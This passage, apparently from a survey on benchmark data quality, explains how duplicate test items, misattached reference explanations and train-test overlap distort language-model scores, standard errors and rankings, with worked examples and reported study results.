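These examples are invented. No study has measured how much duplicate or misattached explanations change scores on MedMCQA, and Pal and colleagues scored only the accuracy of the answers. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) documents a related error in MedExQA. It excluded a question about which cranial nerve is associated with chewing because the answer key gave the ninth nerve instead of the fifth. Kim and colleagues score an explanation 0 if the model's answer doesn't match the key, so a model that correctly explained the role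 of the fifth nerve would get no credit for the explanation.

How much a score drops when an answer is compared with the wrong reference depends on the measure. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) had five language models answer 11,528 Reddit questions. They compared each answer with people's replies to the same question, then with replies to a different question chosen at random. BLEU-1, which compares single words, averaged between 21% and 23% for the real pairs and 16.6% for the random ones. BERTScore was between 85% and 87% for the real pairs, only one to three percentage points higher than for the random ones.

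A reference attached to the wrong question might therefore hardly change a BERTScore, but only because BERTScore gives high values even to unrelated texts. The gaps could differ for medical explanations, because an exam question usually has one reference explanation, whereas the Reddit questions had a median of 14 replies and both measures used the best match among them.

BERTScore can also fail to detect false content. *MedMeta* (2026) compares conclusions that six models wrote from genuine medical studies with conclusions they wrote from negated versions. For each model, the two average BERTScores differed by at most 0.01, and four models scored slightly higher with the negated versions.

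*Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with expert ratings of medical explanations. For BLEU, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and two similar measures, the correlations ranged from −0.17 to 0.45. For a language model acting as judge, they were 0.68 to 0.87 when it had an expert's step-by-step explanation as a reference, but only 0.01 to 0.27 without one. Such a judge would probably do badly with a reference from the wrong question, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

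A builder could look for misattached references by finding items that most models answer correctly but whose explanations all get low scores. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, used a similar approach to find faulty questions. Experts reviewed the 20 questions that the fewest models answered correctly and 20 that all 21 models answered correctly. They decided that two of the 40 should be removed and 19 revised.

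### MedExQA's paired explanations

A correct explanation can get a low score only because its wording differs from the reference, as *MCERF* (2026) reports for BLEU and ROUGE-L on engineering questions. To reduce this problem, Kim and colleagues gave each MedExQA question two reference explanations. They cite an average cosine similarity of 78.7% between the two as evidence of sufficient "lexical difference".

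Cosine similarity between embeddings is poor evidence for that claim, because two explanations with the same meaning could score close to 1 even if they are worded completely differently. A low value could mean that the explanations make different points. If 78.7% is high for the model Kim and colleagues used, it supports the different claim that both explanations give the same reasons.

It isn't clear whether 78.7% is high, because Kim and colleagues do not name the embedding model for this figure and similarity scales differ between models. Some benchmark builders have used lower thresholds for near-duplicates. A useful baseline would be the average similarity between explanations of different questions in the same specialty.

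The figure also doesn't match the averages for the five specialties, which range from 73.7% to 80.5%. Their mean is 77.8%, or 76.8% when weighted by number of questions. This small discrepancy doesn't affect the argument.

A direct test would compare the wording of the paired texts. Kim and colleagues print the opening sentences of one pair, about language learning disabilities. Both begin with the same six words and then make the same points in the same order, first about reading and writing, then visual and motor problems, then autism. They share 25 of 62 distinct words, a Jaccard similarity of 0.40. The wording differs, but one text reads like a paraphrase of the other. One pair cannot represent all 965, but anyone could repeat the calculation on the full dataset.

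Kim and colleagues also had people check that the two explanations had distinct writing styles. This check is better evidence than the cosine similarity that the wording differs, although they report no figures for it.

They also tested whether the second explanation improved the scoring. The correlation between automatic scores and human ratings was 0.9347 with one set of explanations and 0.9385 with both. They report no uncertainty for the 0.0038 difference, so it may be due to chance. A small gain would be expected if the second explanations are close paraphrases of the first.

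These correlations are much higher than those of Zhou and colleagues, but they measure something different. Kim and colleagues appear to have compared average scores for whole models, since the human ratings covered the 25 development questions and the automatic scores covered the test set. Wrong answers also received 0 on both kinds of score, so models with more correct answers tended to do better on both.

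### Explanations in training data

An explanation can also give a model the answer to a differently worded test question. Many MedMCQA explanations begin with the correct option, and they often contain other facts that an examiner might ask about. Training on the explanation about standard deviations exposes a model to the answer for two standard deviations, even if its training questions only asked about one. Removing training questions that resemble test questions might not remove that explanation.

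A model can legitimately learn facts from a textbook passage, because medical exams are meant to test such knowledge. However, its score is misleading if researchers use it to estimate performance on facts that were not in the training explanations.

How often this happens in MedMCQA is unknown. It cannot have affected the baseline scores of Pal and colleagues, because they did not train their models on the explanations. Mantha measured a related effect of repeated answers. A rule that ignored the question and picked the option most often correct in training scored 28.1% on 3,842 test questions, compared with 25.0% for guessing. Explanations contain much more information than answers alone, but we can't tell from this result how much they would add.

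A dataset builder who plans to release explanations for training should compare the test questions with both the explanations and the training questions. The builder should first split long passages into short pieces, because one sentence containing the answer may have little effect on the embedding of a whole page.

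## What duplicates inside a test set do to its score

Duplicates inside a test set can change a model's score even if the model has never seen any of the questions. Accuracy is an average over items, so a question that appears ten times counts ten times as much as one that appears once.

### Copies act as weights

Suppose a test has 800 questions that appear once and 20 that appear ten times each, for 1,000 items in total. A model answers 60% of the single questions correctly. It gives the same answer to every copy of a repeated question, so it gets all ten right or all ten wrong. Its score depends on how many of the 20 repeated questions it answers correctly.

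| Repeated questions answered correctly | Score on all 1,000 items | Score with one item per group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 68.0% | 61.0% | +7.0 pp |
| 16 of 20 | 64.0% | 60.5% | +3.5 pp |
| 12 of 20 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0 |
| 8 of 20 | 56.0% | 59.5% | −3.5 pp |
| 0 of 20 | 48.0% | 58.5% | −10.5 pp |

Duplicates raise a model's score if it does better on the repeated questions than on the rest, and lower its score if it does worse. If it does equally well on both, its score doesn't change.

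Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, gives a general formula for this effect:

score on all items = (1 − d) × score on distinct items + d × score on surplus copies.

Here d is the share of items that are surplus copies, which is 180/1,000 = 0.18 in the example. If the model answers 16 of the repeated questions correctly, the formula gives 0.82 × 60.5% + 0.18 × 80% = 64.0%. The duplicates therefore change the score by d times the gap between accuracy on the surplus copies and accuracy on the distinct items.

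This limits how much a few copies can change a score. Surplus copies make up 3.9% of TMMLU+. If a model answers 60% of the distinct questions correctly, the copies can raise its score by at most 0.039 × 40 = 1.6 pp, and only if it answers all of them correctly. A ten-point gap between its accuracy on the copies and on the distinct questions would change the score by 0.4 pp. But 42% of the items that Huang and colleagues extracted from Taiwan's national exams were reprints. If the team had kept them all, the same gap would have changed the score by 4.2 pp.

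### What copies do to precision

Copies also make a score less precise than it appears. If a model answers all the copies of a question alike, ten copies provide only one piece of information, but that one answer moves the total by ten. A group of m copies adds m² times as much variance to the total as a single item does. The effective sample size is the number of independent items that would give the same precision:

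(Σm)² / Σm²

The sums run over all groups, and an item with no duplicates is a group of one. In the example, Σm is 1,000 and Σm² is 800 × 1² + 20 × 10² = 2,800, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/2,800 ≈ 357. At a score of 64%, the standard error rises from about 1.5 pp to 2.5 pp, and the 95% confidence interval widens from 61–67% to 59–69%.

The test has 820 distinct questions but is only as precise as one with 357 equally weighted questions, because 20 of the 820 account for a fifth of the score.

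When all groups have the same size m, survey statisticians use a simpler formula. The design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance of a score, is

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The intraclass correlation ρ measures how much more alike a model's results are within a group than between groups. It is 1 if the model always answers copies alike, and 0 if its results within a group are no more alike than those on unrelated questions. The effective sample size is the number of items divided by the design effect. The 250 pairs of exact copies in the first section contain 500 items and have a design effect of 2, so their effective sample size is 250, as before.

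Models may answer reworded copies differently, which lowers ρ. If ρ were 0.5 in the example with 20 groups of ten, the effective sample size would be about 526 and the standard error would be 2.1 pp.

Small groups of duplicates add little to the standard error even when ρ is 1. If all 23,072 items of TMMLU+ formed one test, its 821 duplicate groups, which average just over two items each, would increase the standard error by about 4%.

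### How alike the answers are in practice

MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 250 questions, each in ten languages, for a total of 2,500 items. Miller scored Anthropic models on it and found a standard error of 0.86 pp when treating all items as independent, but 1.62 pp when grouping the translations of each question. These figures imply a design effect of about 3.5 and a ρ of about 0.28. The 2,500 items therefore give about as much precision as 700 independent ones, which is more than the 250 distinct questions would suggest. Rewordings in a single language would probably have a higher ρ, because a model's command of the language wouldn't differ between copies.

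Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, which fills in school mathematics templates with different details. Questions from the same template are not copies, but a small mathematics model tended to get all of them right or all of them wrong. ρ was about 0.74, which is high partly because Qiu averaged 16 attempts at each problem, removing some of the random variation.

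Qiu then repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems from different numbers of templates. The table shows how much the scores varied and how often two kinds of 95% interval contained the model's score on the whole pool of problems.

| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, items treated as independent | Coverage, templates resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 pp | 99% | 98% |
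| 50 × 2 | 3.9 pp | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 pp | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 pp | 51% | 85% |

With ten templates, the usual interval was wrong about half the time. Its width stayed near 13.5 percentage points in every row, so a reader could not have noticed the problem from the reported result.

The design effect predicts that scores from ten templates will vary 2.8 times as much as scores from 100, but the measured ratio was 3.5. Qiu attributes the difference to the limited supply of 250 templates. Scores from tests that use 100 of them vary less from draw to draw than they would with an unlimited supply, which makes scores from tests with fewer templates look more variable by comparison.

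Any grouping that separates easy questions from hard ones will produce some correlation, so a high ρ doesn't prove that items are copies. When Qiu grouped the problems of MATH-500, another mathematics benchmark, by subject and difficulty, ρ was 0.40, higher than the value implied by the MGSM translations.

### Clustered errors and the bootstrap

A researcher who knows which items belong together can calculate the standard error without assuming a value for ρ. The clustered standard error, which Miller recommends for related questions, is

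SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over groups of [sum of (s − s̄) within the group]² ).

Each item's score s is 1 or 0, and s̄ is the average. In the example, the average is 64%, so a correct single item differs from it by 0.36 and adds 0.36² ≈ 0.13 to the sum. Ten correct copies add (10 × 0.36)² ≈ 13, and ten incorrect copies add (10 × 0.64)² ≈ 41. The total over all groups is about 564, which gives a standard error of √564/1,000, or 2.4 pp. The earlier shortcut gave a slightly higher 2.5 pp because it assumed the model was equally good at repeated and single questions.

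If a model's results within a group are unrelated, the extra terms tend to cancel, and the clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one. If the results within a group always match, each group counts as one observation.

Bootstrapping over groups can also estimate the standard error, without a formula. The researcher draws 820 groups at random from the 820 in the test, allowing repeats, and computes the score on every item of each group drawn. The researcher repeats this a few thousand times and takes the standard deviation of the scores as the standard error. Drawing individual items instead would separate the copies and give a result close to the misleading 1.5 pp. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a plain average, but it helps with more complicated scores.

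Both methods become unreliable when there are few groups, as the last row of Qiu's table shows. Having many single items doesn't fully solve this. In the example, the 20 large groups contribute two thirds of the variance, so the standard error depends mostly on 20 questions. For tests with few groups, Qiu suggests estimating ρ from other questions and multiplying the width of the usual interval by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). On GSM-Symbolic, this raised coverage to 93–98% for tests with fewer than 100 templates.

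The right resampling method also depends on what a new version of the test would look like. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), which studies chance in leaderboard rankings, distinguishes benchmarks with a fixed mix of sources from those whose sources have shared effects on the results. Resampling should draw items within each source in the first case and whole sources in the second. Duplicate groups normally belong to the second case, because a new test probably wouldn't repeat the same 20 questions ten times each.

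Researchers don't have to write the code themselves. The Python library *evalci* (2026) implements clustered errors and paired comparisons for evaluation results.

### When two models change places

Copies can reverse the ranking of two models that answer different questions correctly. Suppose model A is the one that scored 64.0%, with 480 single items and 16 repeated questions correct. Model B gets the same 480 single items right plus 20 more, but only 12 of the 16 repeated questions that A got right. B scores 62.0% on all items, but it leads A by 62.4% to 60.5% when only one item per group is counted.

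For such comparisons, Miller recommends analysing the difference between the two models' scores on each item. The same clustered formula then applies to these differences instead of the scores.

| Analysis | A's score minus B's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All items, treated as independent | +2.0 pp | +0.5 to +3.5 |
| All items, clustered errors | +2.0 pp | −1.9 to +5.9 |
| One item per group | −2.0 pp | −3.1 to −0.8 |

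Ignoring the copies makes A look significantly better than B, and removing them reverses the result. Clustered standard errors prevent the false claim about A, but they don't change the score, so they can't show B's lead.

The reversal in this example requires many copies. Allamanis's formula implies that the order reverses only if the trailing model's lead on the surplus copies is more than (1 − d)/d times its deficit on the distinct items. That factor is 4.6 for d = 0.18 and about 25 for the 3.9% of TMMLU+, where a model that trails by 1 percentage point on distinct items would have to lead by about 25 points on the surplus copies. At that rate, duplicates will rarely reorder models unless the models are almost tied.

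No published study of language models appears to have removed only the duplicates inside a test set and measured the change in scores and ranks. The SMART filter also removed easy questions, and *SimpleQA Verified* favoured difficult ones. Huang and colleagues have released their lists of matching items in TMMLU+, so anyone with item-level results could measure the change on that benchmark.

Several studies change the weights of test items for reasons other than duplication. Siska and colleagues grouped items by which models answered them correctly and kept one item from each group. In comparisons of up to 14 models, some models moved by as many as five places in the ranking. But the same models can answer two unrelated items correctly, so this result shows that rankings depend on the mix of questions and doesn't show the effect of duplicates.

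They also tried 100,000 random sets of weights, which changed accuracy by up to 10%. With so many random weightings of a test with 1,000 to 1,200 items, the largest changes would be expected to be about that size even if no two items were related. On ANLI, a test of logical inference, the top two models swapped places in about half of the weightings, which suggests that they were already nearly tied.

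Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, come closer to the question. They grouped similar prompts by their embeddings and gave every group equal weight. Their tests used attack prompts from Garak, a tool for finding security weaknesses in language models. They estimate that current methods overstate the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. For one set of attacks, the results of two small models depended heavily on the grouping:

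| Weighting | Mamba-2.8B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt equal | 31% | 21% |
| Groups found by embeddings | 26% | 24% |
| Groups labelled by people | 20% | 23% |

The ten-point gap between the models shrank to two points with the embedding groups and reversed with the human groups. The groups contained related prompts as well as near-duplicates, so the table may overstate the effect of removing copies alone. It still shows that the choice of groups can change which model scores higher.

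Accounting for groups of related questions can remove the evidence for a ranking even if the ranking stays the same. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro and checked whether its 12,032 questions were enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as big as the one observed. There were too few questions for four of the nine pairs, and for six pairs after Kotawala clustered the questions by their 14 subjects.

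The fourth and fifth models were 6.6 pp apart. Detecting that gap would take 432 independent questions, or 13,621 after accounting for clustering by subject. ρ was only 0.036 for this pair, but each subject had about 859 questions, so the design effect was 31.5. Duplicate groups usually have a high ρ and few items instead. Kotawala's calculation treats the 14 subjects as a sample of possible subjects. If a new version of the test would cover the same 14, the fixed-mix method in *SOTA or Luck?* fits better, and Kotawala's correction may be too large.

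Other work supports the idea that rankings are least reliable between models with nearly equal scores. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) selected items that showed little bias towards particular families of models. Overall rankings stayed stable, but on four of five benchmarks, closely ranked models swapped places more often than with matched random selections. Stanford AI Lab reports a larger shift in GSM8K, the original set of school mathematics problems, where correcting flawed questions and grading raised DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

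The same weighting problem arises when a leaderboard averages whole benchmarks. *BenchScope* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between model scores on BBH and MMLU-Pro, two of the six benchmarks averaged, so the average counted nearly the same information twice. Removing MMLU-Pro left the ranking largely intact (Kendall's tau of 0.946), but the leading model fell to fourth.

### Deleting, weighting or clustering

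A researcher who has identified the duplicate groups can delete the surplus copies, keep all items but give each a weight of 1/m, or keep the equal weights and cluster the errors. In the original example, with 16 repeated questions correct, the results are:

| Remedy | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All items, clustered errors | 64.0% | 2.4 pp |
| One item per group | 60.5% | 1.7 pp |
| All items, each weighted 1/m | 60.5% | 1.7 pp |

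Deleting 180 items makes the score more precise, because no single question has a large influence on it any more. Deletion is the best choice for exact copies that arose by accident, and it also avoids running the same question ten times.

Weighting is better than keeping one copy at random when a model answers reworded copies differently. Suppose the model gets seven of the ten copies right in every group. With weights of 1/m, each group counts as 0.7. If the researcher keeps one copy at random, each group counts as 1 or 0, and the choice of copies alone changes the score by about 0.25 pp in a typical draw. That change is small compared with the standard error, so running the model on every copy is worthwhile mainly when the researcher needs all the answers anyway. The weighted score still needs a clustered standard error, because the copies in a group are related.

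Grouping mistakes also do more harm under some remedies than others. If a filter wrongly groups the scurvy and rickets questions, deletion removes a valid item, and weighting halves the influence of both. Clustering leaves their weights unchanged and will hardly change the standard error if the model's results on the two questions are unrelated. It therefore makes sense to delete or reweight only confirmed copies, and to cluster looser families such as templated questions.

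### When repetition belongs in a test

Some tests should give frequent questions more weight. If a company wants to know how often its support chatbot will answer customers correctly, and a tenth of them ask how to reset a password, that question should count for a tenth of the score. Deleting the repeats would make the score measure how many kinds of request the chatbot can handle instead.

Allamanis proposes deciding whether to keep duplicates in a test set by how the tool will be used. A tool that suggests the next word as a programmer types will rarely be used on duplicated code, because programmers paste copied passages instead of typing them. A tool that makes disguised code readable will repeatedly process the same copied libraries, so its test set should include duplicates.

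The frequencies have to come from the use being measured, and logs don't always provide that. In *How Many User Prompts are New?*, Dunlap, Lu and colleagues studied 355,575 contests on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Variations of "hi" made up 2.1% of the data. Other repeated prompts were favourite trick questions, such as how many r's are in "strawberry", which became more common when a new model came out. These repeats reflect how people test models, and may be a poor guide to how they use them at work. The site removes repeated greetings before calculating its final rankings.

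When duplicates give known questions more weight in the score, developers also have a reason to tune their models for those questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found high rates of repetition in Chatbot Arena prompts, both within a month and between months, and warned that models could learn these patterns.

The case for keeping repeats is weaker for exam benchmarks. Someone predicting a model's result on next year's Chilean teacher exam might reasonably give more weight to questions that the ministry often reuses. But an item's presence in two reactor-operator question banks isn't evidence of how often operators need that knowledge. Even when frequency matters, the benchmark's builder can store one copy with an explicit weight, which makes the decision visible and easy to change.

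Other tests repeat questions to measure consistency, and deleting the paraphrases would defeat that purpose. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) systematically paraphrased benchmark questions and compared the results. It concluded that benchmarks may compare models reasonably well but overestimate their absolute performance.

Plain accuracy is a poor summary of a test that uses variants to measure consistency. Suppose a test has 20 groups of ten variants, and two models each answer 80% of the items correctly. The first gets all ten right in 16 groups and none in the other four, while the second gets eight of ten right in every group. The share of groups with every variant correct is 80% for the first model and 0% for the second. A consistency test should report that share alongside average accuracy.

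Adding variants also does much less than adding new templates to make the average more precise. Qiu calculates that, with a ρ of 0.74, going from five to ten problems per template reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%.

### What to report with a score

Miller suggests listing the number of groups next to the number of questions. For a test with duplicates, readers also need the size of the largest group, the rule used to form the groups, and the weight of each item. A report on the example could read: "64.0% on 1,000 items in 820 groups, the largest with ten items (clustered standard error 2.4 pp); 60.5% with one item per group (standard error 1.7 pp)."

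Reporting both scores shows how much the copies matter without requiring the reader to agree with either weighting. If the test is meant to reflect real use, the report should also say where the frequencies come from. A comparison of two models should report the difference between their scores with a paired, clustered standard error, because separate intervals don't show how often the models succeed on the same questions. Publishing each item's result and group identifier would let others repeat the analysis with a different grouping.

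## When test items also appear in labelled training data

A labelled training set pairs each question with its answer, so a model that trains on a copy of a test item can later answer that item from memory. The effect on the score depends on how many test items have a copy and how much the copies help:

score = (1 − d) × accuracy on clean items + d × accuracy on seen items.

A test item is seen if the training data contains a copy of it, and clean otherwise. The formula has the same form as the one for copies inside a test set, but d is now the share of test items that are seen.

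The 5.46% overlap that Hong and colleagues found in KMMLU is a realistic value for d. *KMMLU* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, offers 208,522 questions for training models. Suppose a model trained on them answers 60% of the clean items correctly and answers every seen item correctly from memory. Its score is 0.9454 × 60% + 0.0546 × 100% = 62.2%, 2.2 percentage points above its accuracy on clean items.

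As before, the effect is d times the gap between accuracy on seen items and accuracy on clean items. When clean accuracy is 60%, that gap can't exceed 40 pp, so an overlap of under 1%, as in TMMLU+, could add at most 0.4 pp, while an overlap of one item in three could add up to 13 pp. This limit covers only the direct gain on the seen items. Training on exam questions can also teach a model the subject, which would raise its accuracy on clean items too.

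### Why seen and clean items are hard to compare

A researcher who knows which test items are seen can easily measure the gap in accuracy between seen and clean items, but the gap may have causes other than memory. In the KMMLU example, suppose the reused questions cover basic facts, and the model would have answered 80% of them correctly without any copies in its training data. Its score would then have been 61.1% without the overlap, so the copies added only 1.1 pp, half the inflation estimated from the gap. If the seen items were harder than the rest, the gap would understate the inflation.

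If a fraction d of the test items also appear in the training data, the score is inflated by d times the difference between the model's accuracy on those items and the accuracy it would have had on them without training on the copies. Measuring this difference requires a comparable model that never trained on the copies.

### Early measurements

*Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) examined three widely used sets of factual questions, which had random splits and no exact duplicates. For each of 1,000 test questions per set, annotators read up to 50 training questions with similar answers and looked for a paraphrase with the same answer. They found one for 32.5% of the sampled questions in Natural Questions, 33.6% in TriviaQA and 27.5% in WebQuestions. In 81 of 100 pairs examined more closely, the two questions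 differed by only a word or two.

The table shows the share of Natural Questions items that five systems answered correctly.

| System | All questions | Paraphrase in training | Only the answer in training | Neither in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 51.4% | 71.3% | 48.3% | 34.5% |
| RAG | 44.5% | 70.7% | 34.9% | 24.8% |
| T5-11B | 36.6% | 77.2% | 22.2% | 9.4% |
| BART | 26.5% | 67.6% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
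| Nearest neighbour | 26.7% | 69.4% | 7.0% | 0.0% |

FID and RAG look up passages in Wikipedia, while T5-11B and BART answer from what they learned in training. The nearest-neighbour system compares embeddings to find the most similar training question, then returns that question's answer. It can only give answers that appear in the training data, yet it scored slightly higher than BART. Allamanis recommends running such a system on any benchmark, because a surprisingly good result can reveal duplicates.

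The 32.5% of test questions that had a paraphrase in the training data accounted for about 83% of BART's correct answers but only 45% of FID's. The total score doesn't show this difference between the systems.

The gaps in the table can't be read as estimates of inflation, because the questions with no overlap may also be harder. Lewis and colleagues expected common answers, such as countries and public figures, to be rarer among them. In *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, Liu, Lewis and colleagues later examined what makes new questions hard, and separated questions that combine familiar elements in new ways from those about unfamiliar people, places or things. Difficulty alone can't explain BART's 0.8%, since FID answered 34.5% of the same questions. But FID could also consult Wikipedia, so the comparison doesn't measure how much BART gained from the copies.

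In *Do We Train on Test Data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) found and replaced duplicates in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs that each have 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They used embeddings to find each test image's nearest neighbour in the training set, then inspected the pairs by hand. Including copies within the test sets, 3.25% of test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% in CIFAR-100 had duplicates.

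In "Do We Train on Test Data?", Barz and Denzler replaced the CIFAR test images that had duplicates in the training data with new images from the same source, then tested six types of neural network. The average error rate rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The paper's abstract gives the change as 9% to 14% relative to the original error rate. The networks' ranking stayed the same on CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 only two nearly tied networks swapped places.

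Replacing the duplicated test images avoids comparing seen items with clean ones, but the new images may be harder or easier than the old ones. ResNet-110 had an error rate of 2.9% on the CIFAR-100 test images with a copy in the training data and 26.1% on the whole test set. Its overall error rate rose to 29.2% after the replacement. These figures imply an error rate of at least 35% on the new images, compared with about 28% on the test images that stayed. Some of the 2.73 pp difference may therefore be due to the new images being harder.

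Studies of program code also found that duplicates raise scores. Allamanis trained a small model to predict the next token in JavaScript files. It was 55.1% accurate on a test set that included files with copies in the training data, and 49.1% accurate once those files were removed. The same kind of model trained on data without duplicates reached 49.2%, so training on the copies did not improve the model on new code. Larger versions of the model gained more from duplicates, so overlap can make a large model look better than a small one that handles new code equally well. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) reports significantly lower scores on three datasets after removing test entries with copies in the training data.

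Other checks found that duplicates had almost no effect on scores. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) trained image classifiers on a very large collection before adapting them to smaller tasks. It removed near-duplicates from its test sets and found that they "barely affect the results". A test image that also appears in the large collection may not have the same label there as in the later test.

### Retraining without the copies

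Zhang and colleagues, who searched collections of image-caption ratings for overlap, also retrained models to measure how much the copies affected scores. The models are captioning metrics, programs that rate how well a caption describes an image. They are trained on human ratings and tested on whether they rank captions in the same order as people do, so human ratings also serve as the answer key. The score is Kendall's tau, multiplied by 100.

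Polaris, Nebula and Spica are three recent collections of human ratings of captions. Each came with its own metric, with Polos trained on Polaris, DENEB on Nebula and Pearl on Spica. The training and test sets within each collection have little or no overlap, but the collections overlap with one another. The Spica training set contains 68.4% of the Polaris test samples, and the Nebula training set contains 50.2% of them. For 96.7% of the captions shared by the Spica training set and the Polaris test set, the average human rating is also identical, so the training data includes the test answers as well as the captions.

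A sample in Polaris is one person's rating of one caption. The Spica training set contains only 32% of the distinct captions in the Polaris test set, but a larger share of the ratings, because the shared captions are the ones that several people rated. The larger share is the relevant one for the score, which treats every rating as a separate sample.

Zhang and colleagues trained Pearl and DENEB on the released training sets and on versions without any sample whose image and caption also appear in a test set. They trained each version three times with different random seeds. Pearl's score on the Polaris test set was 61.3 with the released data and 57.6 without the duplicates. But removing the duplicates also cut Pearl's training data by 13.7%, and having less data could by itself have weakened the metric.

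They separated the two effects with a difference-in-differences. They took the gain from the released data on the duplicated test samples and subtracted the gain on test samples whose images were not in the training data. A general loss of quality should lower scores on both groups, while the loss of memorised samples should lower scores only on the duplicated ones.

They also trained control versions with the same amount of data removed. For Pearl's control, they removed samples that resembled the duplicates but appeared in no test set, so all the duplicates stayed. For DENEB's control, they removed samples at random. The table gives each version's gain over the version without duplicates, in points of tau.

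| Training data | Gain on duplicated samples | Gain on unseen images | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl, released | +6.45 | +1.20 | +5.24 | 4.08 to 6.42 |
| Pearl, similar samples removed | +7.37 | +0.18 | +7.19 | 6.09 to 8.31 |
| DENEB, released | +0.92 | +0.59 | +0.33 | −0.10 to 0.76 |
| DENEB, random samples removed | +0.68 | +0.34 | +0.34 | 0.02 to 0.67 |

Pearl's control had a smaller training set but still showed the full gain on duplicated samples, so the amount of data doesn't explain the gain. For DENEB, any effect specific to duplicates was below one point, and the main comparison is consistent with no effect.

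Comparing scores on seen and unseen samples would have been badly misleading here, because the unseen samples are easier to rank. The released version of Pearl, trained with the duplicates, scored about 35 on the duplicated samples and 61 on the unseen images, so a researcher might conclude that the copies lowered its scores. But Pearl scored 28.2 and 59.4 even when trained without them. Among the unseen samples, 24% have the lowest possible rating, usually because the caption doesn't fit the image at all, and metrics easily put those below the rest. Only 3% of the duplicated samples have that rating.

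That difference in make-up could also distort the difference-in-differences if tau is more sensitive to model changes in one group than in the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the lowest-rated samples. Pearl's duplicate-specific gain was 4.74 points (interval 2.88 to 6.58), so the result doesn't depend on the easy captions.

The gain also grew during training. On the duplicated samples, the versions of Pearl trained on the duplicates were ahead by 2.5 points after one pass through the data, 7.3 after three and 10.4 after five. The last figure is the least certain, because only one run with the duplicates and one without lasted that long. On all other test samples, every run stayed within half a point of the others. A mere lack of useful data would not explain why the versions trained without the duplicates fell further behind on exactly those samples.

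This growth makes the inflation in any single run hard to predict. Developers usually keep the version with the best validation score, but Pearl's validation score varied by at most half a point between passes. Small random differences in that score could therefore decide whether they keep a version with little inflation or a lot.

Duplicates also changed Pearl's place in the ranking. It came 12th when trained without them, but the version trained on the released data would have been ahead of every other ranked metric on the Polaris test set in 99.8% of bootstrap draws.

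Zhang and colleagues say that the headline results in the original papers "are not in question". Each paper tested its own metric on sets with at most 0.1% of their samples in that metric's training data. Overlap becomes a problem when later papers reuse a metric on another collection. For example, the papers on DENEB and Pearl both use Polos as a baseline on the Nebula test set, although Polos's training data contain 24.4% of that set. Training on those samples raised the score of the Polos design by 1.69 points, so the overlap would have made the newer metrics' lead look smaller than it was.

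Some later metrics train on several collections at once. One of these is EXPERT, whose training files contain half of the Polaris test samples and a quarter of the Nebula test samples. Its paper reports scores on both test sets. Zhang and colleagues did not retrain EXPERT and don't claim that its scores are inflated.

### Repetition and the learner

Pearl gained much more than DENEB, even though both had test ratings in their training data. One likely cause is repetition. Spica stores a caption once for every person who rated it, while Nebula stores it once with the average rating. Pearl therefore trained on each duplicated caption 6.4 times per pass on average, and DENEB trained on it once.

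The type of model matters too. To test this, Zhang and colleagues divided the images in each training set into five parts and trained five models, each without one of the parts. Four models had therefore seen each duplicated sample and one had not. Comparing their scores measures how much training on a copy helps, without having to remove all duplicates from the data.

| Training set → test set | Ridge regression | Three-layer network |
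|---|---|---|
| Nebula → Polaris | +2.0 | +3.2 |
| Spica → Polaris | +2.1 | +8.4 |
| Polaris → Spica | +3.2 | +10.7 |
| Polaris → Nebula | +5.6 | +21.4 |

Ridge regression is a simple linear method with little capacity to memorise individual samples. The network can memorise far more, and in every row it gained more than ridge regression from the same copies. The first two rows also fit the explanation based on repetition, since the network gained more from Spica's repeated samples than from Nebula's single ones, while ridge regression gained almost the same from both. But Spica is also much larger than Nebula and covers a different part of the Polaris test set, so these rows don't isolate the effect of repetition.

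For exam benchmarks, this means d alone isn't enough to predict the inflation. Ten copies of a test question in the training data probably inflate the score more than one copy does, although d is the same.

### When overlap has little effect

Overlap can't raise a score much if the model already does well on clean items. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (Larson and Leach, 2026) studied classifiers that identify malicious programs from pictures of their bytes. It compared random splits with splits that had no near-duplicates across training and test data. Without near-duplicates across the split, the main model's accuracy was 3.7 to 10.5 percentage points lower on five of seven datasets and did not measurably change on the other two.

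About a third of Malimg's test images had near-duplicates in the training data. The model was 99.1% accurate on the other test images, so the duplicates could have raised its overall score by less than 1 percentage point (pp). MalNet-Tiny's published split had a similar overlap of 36.2%, but accuracy was about 22 pp lower on test images without near-duplicates in training than on those with them, after adjusting for how easy each type of program is to recognise. Multiplying the overlap by this gap gives an estimated inflation of 0.362 × 22 = 8.0 pp, close to the 8.4 pp found by retraining on random splits.

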